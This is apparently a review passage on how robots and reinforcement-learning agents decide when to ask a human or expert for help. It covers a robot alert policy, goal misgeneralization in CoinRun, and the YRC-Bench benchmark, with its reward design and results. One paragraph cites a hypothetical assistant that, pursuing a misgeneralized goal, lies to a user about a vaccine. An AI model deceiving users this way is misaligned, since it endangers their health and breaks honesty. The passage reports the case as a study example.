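Skill matters more when the helper has to solve the robot's problem. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore tunnels and other difficult terrain. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator can place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. Novices and experts place different waypoints, and some interventions don't help. The model treats both the operator's expertise and the usefulness of help in the current situation as hidden.

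The policy learns by offline reinforcement learning, using records of past missions without trying out its own decisions during training. The records came from 134 simulated missions, supplemented with waypoints from a model of real operators. Offline learning tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in the records, so the training penalises high estimates for them.

A network takes as input the robot's recent movements, its progress, the time since its last alert and a local map. It estimates the long-term reward of alerting the operator and of carrying on, and chooses the option with the higher estimate. During training, it also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. These predictions correspond to *p* and *e* in the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*, though the policy doesn't subtract one from the other.

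The reward for an alert depends on what happens next:

- if the operator intervenes and the explored area grows by *a* square metres, the robot earns 1 + 10/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>);
- if the operator intervenes and nothing improves, it loses 1;
- if the operator doesn't intervene and the robot makes progress anyway, it loses 1;
- if the operator doesn't intervene and the robot stays stuck, it earns 1.

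The first formula gives between 6 and 11 for any successful intervention. A gain of 1 square metre earns 8.3 and a gain of 5 earns 10.9, so a skilled operator's help counts for only a little more than mediocre help. The last rule rewards an alert whenever the robot's trouble justifies it, even if no one could respond, so the robot has no reason to stop calling an operator who isn't there.

### Results for novices and experts

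Jiang and colleagues first ran 100 simulated trials, 50 with novice operators and 50 with experts. They modelled the operators on 27 people from an earlier study. The simplest comparison method raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Another applied cut-offs to the two predictions. A third, LinUCB, learned which choice gave the highest immediate reward, without considering later rewards.

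| Alert rule | Experts: area explored | Recovery time | Area per alert | Novices: area explored | Recovery time | Area per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199.0 m² | 70.5 s | 8.3 m² | 189.7 m² | 100.6 s | 4.7 m² |
| Cut-offs on predictions | 218.6 m² | 43.8 s | 14.6 m² | 205.4 m² | 63.5 s | 10.8 m² |
| LinUCB | 224.3 m² | 38.7 s | 16.8 m² | 205.8 m² | 56.7 s | 13.2 m² |
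| Learned policy, no predictions | 220.2 m² | 40.4 s | 17.4 m² | 198.6 m² | 45.7 s | 14.8 m² |
| Full learned policy | 232.0 m² | 29.1 s | 21.1 m² | 217.0 m² | 41.2 s | 16.7 m² |

Compared with the fixed thresholds, the full policy increased the explored area by 17% with experts and 14% with novices. Recovery time fell more with novices, by 59 seconds compared with 41 with experts. The researchers separately replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. Help added 7.7 square metres on average, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 9.0, so the robot would not simply have recovered by itself.

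Dividing the average area by the average area per alert suggests that the full policy asked novices for help slightly more often than it asked experts, raising about 13 alerts per trial compared with 11. Ask4Help's policy also asked more often when working with its worst experts. The likely reason in both cases is that a robot that gets poor help soon needs help again.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with the fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

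| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did better on all of these measures. Recovery time fell from 14 to 11 seconds, though this could be due to chance, and people's trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. The simulated operators had always answered at once, so it is encouraging that the policy worked with people who could answer slowly or ignore it. But the participants were mostly novices, and the finding that the policy also suits experts comes only from simulation.

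The experiments don't establish that the policy infers an operator's expertise. The policy keeps no record of each person and doesn't calculate a probability that the operator is a novice. It could pick up signs of skill from the robot's recent progress, but it could also do well by learning how much the average operator's help achieves in each kind of situation. Its predictions of helpfulness averaged 0.63 for the 20 participants, close to the true average of 0.65. The true values varied little between people, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a predictor that ignored who was helping could have come almost as close. Jiang and colleagues leave user-specific models and learning during a mission to later work. A direct test would put the robot in the same difficult spot after a series of good interventions and after a series of bad ones, and check whether it asks for help less often after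 the bad ones.

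## YRC-Bench: asking an expert the agent has never worked with

Jiang and colleagues' robots learned when to call an operator by training on records of missions in which operators had helped them. An agent that first works with its expert after deployment has no such records, and its tasks may also differ from those it trained on. Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench to study such agents. The benchmark grew out of a smaller study by the same four researchers, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which used a single video game.

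### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and every other outcome, such as hitting a monster, earns nothing. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can collect the full reward by learning to run right. When the coin is elsewhere, such an agent jumps over it and keeps running.

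Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has learned to schedule meetings in restaurants. It keeps doing so when this endangers the user's health, and lies about a vaccine to keep the meeting in a restaurant. Asking for help is difficult for an agent like this because it doesn't detect that anything is wrong.

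Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on the ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 of these altered levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step. The researchers set no penalty for asking, because its size would vary between users. Instead, they compared rules for when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each.

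Five of the rules used the agent's confidence in its actions. Under one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most probable action fell below a threshold. The thresholds were percentiles of the agent's confidence on the training levels, so its confidence was below the 20th-percentile threshold on 20% of training steps. In the altered levels, the same threshold led to requests on about 20% of steps, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. So the agent was about as confident when it was pursuing the wrong goal as when it was succeeding.

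The agent collected the coin more often with any of the five rules than it did alone, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But an agent that asked at random steps did significantly better than all five. Under the confidence rules, the agent rarely asked when it met the coin on the way. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, after it had already made its mistake. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work better because many of them come early, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

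### Looking for unusual scenes

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector whose network learns to map familiar observations close to a central point. The agent asks for help when a new observation lands far from that point. A version that used the game's images barely beat the confidence rules, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. A version that used the features the agent's own network had computed from the image did better, but only about as well as asking at random. With this version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests were not correlated with seeing a misplaced coin.

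To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the altered levels themselves, with the expert present. At each step, these networks chose whether the agent or the expert would act. One took the game's images as input, and the other took the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

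The network given the images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). It asked mainly near ledges, where the coin often lay in these levels, so the expert could make sure the agent jumped to the right spot.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, because the agent never needed to notice it in training. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on what one network learned to use. If the conclusion is right, no threshold on these features can make the agent ask when it sees the coin. The network that asked near ledges timed its requests well without seeing the coin. But it learned that ledges matter by training on test levels, which a deployed agent wouldn't have done.

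### The Yield and Request Control problem

Danesh and colleagues turned this experiment into a general problem, Yield and Request Control, or YRC. A novice and an expert take turns controlling one body, which can be a robot or a character in a game. At each step *t*, a coordination policy *μ* decides who chooses the next action:

*x*<sub>t</sub> ~ *μ*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *φ*<sub>t</sub>), where *x*<sub>t</sub> is either "novice" or "expert".

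Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state, and *φ*<sub>t</sub> is the information the designer extracts from the novice's network in that state, such as its action probabilities. The coordination policy is a help-requesting policy that can get help only by handing control to the expert. It has no access to the expert's internals.

The novice has mastered the training tasks, but only the expert has mastered the test tasks, which come from a different distribution and are usually harder. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, calls the variant in which the coordination policy must also learn without the expert YRC-0. The designer then has little to train on. An agent that learned from rewards on the training tasks would learn never to ask, because the novice succeeds there by itself and each request reduces the reward.

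### The reward and the score

When the novice acts, the reward is the task's own reward *R*. When the expert acts, the reward is

*R* − *αR̄*,

where *R̄* is the average reward per step that the expert earns on the test tasks, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the query cost. Suppose the expert earns 8 points per game and takes 40 steps, so *R̄* = 0.2. With *α* = 0.5, each expert step costs 0.1. If the expert takes 10 steps, the agent loses 1 point, and if the expert plays the whole game, the agent loses 4. With *α* = 1, handing over the whole game earns nothing on average.

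Because users will value an expert's time differently, Danesh and colleagues test each method at six values of *α*, from 1/6 to 1. They plot the average return, which is the total reward per episode, against *α* and use the area under the curve as the method's score. Suppose the novice earns 4 points per game by itself. Three simple methods would then have these returns:

| Method | *α* = 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 | Area |
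|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Never ask | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Always ask up to *α* = 3/6, then never | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Always asking scores lower than never asking, even though the expert is twice as good as the novice. The two strategies would score the same if the novice earned about 42% of what the expert earns.

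This query cost depends only on how many steps the expert takes, so it is the same for ten one-step interruptions as for one turn of ten steps. Nguyen, one of the four researchers, later released *DuoAI*, a software package for pairs of agents (Nguyen, 2025). The reward in DuoAI's *Problem setting* has a second penalty for each change of control between the novice and the expert, in either direction. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for each expert step and 0.5 for each change. In the middle of a task, an unbroken turn of ten steps then has a total penalty of 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, while ten separate turns of one step have a total penalty of 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12. Ask4Help's penalty for the first request, by contrast, applied only once per task.

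### Practising with a weaker novice

Even the simplest help-requesting policy has a setting that someone must choose, such as a confidence threshold. Designers normally try several settings on validation tasks that resemble the test tasks, but in this problem they have neither such tasks nor the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the missing situation with three substitutions:

- the training tasks stand in for the test tasks;
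- the novice, which has mastered the training tasks, plays the expert;
- a weakened novice, which does badly on them, plays the novice.

They then run every candidate policy in this simulation and take the best performer to the real test. For a confidence rule, the candidates are eleven thresholds, ranging from the lowest to the highest confidence that the weakened novice shows in training.

The researchers made the weakened novices by giving them less training than the real ones. These novices had half as much training on the grid and video-game tasks, and learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100 on the robot-arm tasks.

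Ideally, the weakened novice would do as badly on the training tasks as the real novice does on the test tasks. Matching them this closely would have taken too much computation, so the researchers accepted any weakened novice whose return was at most five times the real novice's return on the test tasks and at most half the real novice's return on the training tasks. Suppose the real novice earns 8 points on the training tasks and 1 on the test tasks. The ideal weakened novice would earn 1, but one that earns 4 would also be accepted. The expert would then seem to be worth 4 extra points per game when it might be worth 7, and the simulation would favour policies that ask too little.

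Choosing a weakened novice this way requires knowing how well the real novice does on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict a policy's performance without some idea of how the training and test tasks differ. Still, someone has to estimate the novice's performance well or let it attempt the test tasks alone. Letting it try could be a problem when failures are dangerous, which is when an agent most needs to ask for help.

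The simulation also assumes that the expert succeeds as often as the novice does on familiar tasks. It uses that rate for *e* in the inequality *e* − *c* > *p*, and the weakened novice's success rate for *p*. Suppose these rates are 90% and 30%, and the penalty for asking, *c*, is 0.3. Asking then appears to be worth 0.6, twice the value of acting alone. But if the real expert succeeds only half the time, asking is worth 0.2 and the agent should act alone. The simulation can't reveal this because it doesn't include the real expert.

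A weakened novice may also fail differently from the real one. The weakened novice fails because it has had too little practice, and a poorly trained network often has low confidence in its actions. The real novice fails because its situation has changed, and its confidence can stay as high as before, as the CoinRun agent's did. A confidence threshold that catches the weakened novice's mistakes may therefore miss the real novice's.

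### Nineteen environments and 23 methods

YRC-Bench's environments come from three existing collections.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, grid puzzles | 3 | Small grids, such as a 5×5 room with a key and a locked door | Larger grids, such as an 8×8 room | Network trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen, video games | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels | Network trained on the test tasks |
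| CLIPort, tasks for a simulated robot arm | 5 | Familiar shapes and colours | New shapes and colours | Script |

CoinRun is one of the video games in YRC-Bench, which makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin as the 2024 study did. The game therefore tests whether the novice recognises that it lacks a skill, rather than whether it recognises that its goal is wrong.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, a figure that counts each combination of inputs as a separate method:

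- three fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a coin at every step;
- random asking, with a probability chosen in the simulation;
- five confidence rules, such as asking when the two most probable actions are too close together;
- Deep SVDD with seven combinations of the observation, the novice's hidden features and its action probabilities;
- a network trained with PPO on the test tasks and with the real expert, using the same seven combinations.

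The seven PPO networks break the rules of the problem and only estimate the best possible result. People would be a poor standard for comparison because they can't easily tell when an agent needs help. As DuoAI's *Skyline* explains, a situation that is difficult for an agent may be easy for a person, and vice versa.

The researchers report training and testing more than 2,600 policies. There are 2,622 combinations of the 23 methods, 19 environments and six query costs, so each method could apparently use a different policy for each cost, like the last method in the worked example.

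No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Together, the methods whose settings came from the simulation were best in 14 environments, and one of the three fixed rules was best in each of the other five.

The 14 wins are weaker evidence for simulated validation than they may seem. Random asking is identical to one of the fixed rules when its probability is set to 0, 1 or 0.5. If the search tried these values and the simulation always picked the best setting, a fixed rule could win only by chance. The researchers also excluded several environments where they couldn't create a suitable weakened novice, after noticing that simulated validation worked badly in many of them. The remaining 19 are therefore the ones where it was most likely to succeed.

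### What limits the methods

A second test provides better evidence. Danesh and colleagues divide each method into a proposer, which produces candidate policies, and a validator, which chooses among them. They replaced one part at a time with an ideal version in the best method for each environment to see which part limited performance.

The ideal validator tries the candidates on the real test tasks with the real expert. This improved the score very little in most environments, but more in the video games CoinRun and Bossfight. Simulated validation therefore usually chose a setting almost as good as a direct test would have chosen, at least in the 19 environments that remained.

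The ideal proposer trains networks with PPO on the test tasks. Replacing the ordinary proposer with it brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that existing methods consider only very simple policies. Random asking has one adjustable number, and a confidence rule compares one number with a threshold, so neither can learn to ask near ledges but not on flat ground.

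This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A network trained with PPO can represent more complicated policies, but it has also practised on the test tasks with the expert. A complicated policy that had seen only the training tasks might do no better than a threshold. The software includes an environment that could be used to test this, by training a network with the weakened novice and the novice that stands in for the expert. Danesh and colleagues leave that test to future work.

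### When confidence and novelty are useful signals

Confidence rules worked well in a few environments. In the grid puzzle with a key and a locked door, a rule that asked for help when the novice's highest raw score was low did as well as the networks trained on the test tasks. In Climber, a game about climbing upwards, the confidence rules did about as well as those networks. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the novice was confident at difficult but familiar obstacles and hesitated at new kinds of gaps. In a puzzle where the character must avoid lava, both a confidence rule and a novelty detector came close to the best result. The researchers attribute this to a clear separation between safe moves, which the novice makes with confidence, and dangerous ones. A confidence threshold can work in such cases because the novice hesitates where it would otherwise fail.

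The rules did much worse on the robot-arm tasks. The gap was smallest for packing pairs of objects into boxes, where the best rule scored 0.73 and the weakest of the networks trained on the test tasks scored 0.83, or 13.7% more. On the other four tasks, the gap was between 21% and 40%.

We can learn less about novelty detectors from these results. Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings instead of tuning it. Simulated validation also puts a novelty detector at a disadvantage because it uses the same kind of tasks as training. Little in it is new apart from the trouble the weakened novice gets into, so it can't show whether asking in unfamiliar situations would help. An appendix to the earlier version of the paper also describes the detector's rule backwards, with the novice yielding control when the anomaly score is low. The main text gives the correct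 rule, so this is probably a writing error, but if the program did the same, the agent would have asked for help in the most familiar situations.

Even a perfect novelty detector would be an imperfect guide to when the agent needs help. A robot arm may stack blocks just as well when they are a new colour, so asking about every new colour would waste the expert's time. An agent can also fail in a situation that looks entirely familiar.

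In 15 of the 19 environments, mainly the video games and robot-arm tasks, networks trained on the test tasks generally did better when given the raw observations than when given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained only to do tasks alone doesn't develop useful, easily read signals of its own uncertainty. The 2024 study's results also suggest this. Ask4Help's policy did well with only the agent's hidden state, but it had trained with the expert present and so could learn which hidden states led to failure.

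This may also explain why random asking does so well in these two studies. Learned policies clearly beat random requests in VNLA, HANNA and Ask4Help, but they had all trained with a helper or with a teacher that labelled the right moments to ask. The YRC-0 agent has neither, so it relies on general signals such as low confidence. If those signals appear at the wrong moments, random requests can do better because they are spread over the whole task.

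### How the problem differs from earlier work

The expert in YRC-Bench is a black box, and earlier systems such as Ask4Help, VNLA and KnowNo didn't use their helpers' internals either. In the earlier version of the paper, Danesh and colleagues emphasise that the expert is a black box and write that prior work often assumes "full observability of expert behavior" or relies on extensive guidance. However, systems that use the expert's internals, such as Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's, are exceptions.

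The earlier agents had a record of answers, which shows how often asking succeeds. Ask4Help's policy and VNLA's agent received hundreds or thousands of replies from their helpers in training. KnowNo's calibration set contains the correct option for each example, which is the answer a perfect helper would give. YRC-0 is harder because the agent has no such record and the tasks also change. The abstract of the journal version describes YRC-0 as learning to work with an expert in new environments without interacting with the expert in training.

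*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* trains an agent with a single partner across many generated environments. The agent can then cooperate with many new partners on new problems, and it did better than competing methods when working with real people. But the agent works alongside its partners and doesn't have to decide whether an expert should take over.

The ability to take back control isn't new either, because Ask4Help's policy had it. Danesh and colleagues also list AFK and KnowNo among the systems that can only yield control, but AFK's knowledge source and KnowNo's person never controlled the agent's body, so the agent had no control to take back. Electric Elves agents were already taking decisions back from their users in 2002. The word "request" in YRC is also slightly misleading, because the novice acts whenever the coordination policy chooses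 "novice", and the expert can't refuse.

### Experts that are nearly perfect

YRC-Bench's experts are either networks trained on the test tasks until they stopped improving or scripts that reliably complete the task. They answer at once and play equally well in every game, however often the agent asks. The agent isn't told how skilled the expert is, but it would always be right to assume the expert is good. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more variable and biased, and that the penalty for asking may change with the circumstances.

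YRC-Bench also uses the expert to set the query cost, computing *R̄* by running the expert alone on the test tasks. This is harmless in an experiment and makes scores comparable across games. In real use, the expert would have to do many of the tasks before the agent asked its first question, so a user would more likely choose the query cost directly.

None of the tested policies learns about the expert while working with it. Their settings are fixed once the simulation ends, so they keep asking in the same situations even if the expert keeps making mistakes. Rosenthal and colleagues' robot, by contrast, revised its estimates of each helper after every attempt to ask.

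Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, show how much can depend on an expert's quality, though they studied agents that consult an expert while learning. Their experts were ordinary control programs, such as a hand-designed gait for a walking robot. The researchers deliberately made these programs worse by tuning them badly, biasing their actions or adding noise to their observations. They compared methods built on the same learning algorithm, running each method 50 or 100 times on each task.

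Different methods failed with different experts. IBRL did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was about as good as an agent could become alone. Methods that learn corrections to the expert's actions reached their limits when the expert was far from optimal. Others collapsed when the expert was badly tuned at deployment. Berthelot and colleagues turn these findings into a rule for choosing a method before training, but the rule depends partly on the expert's quality, which the designer of a YRC-0 agent doesn't know.
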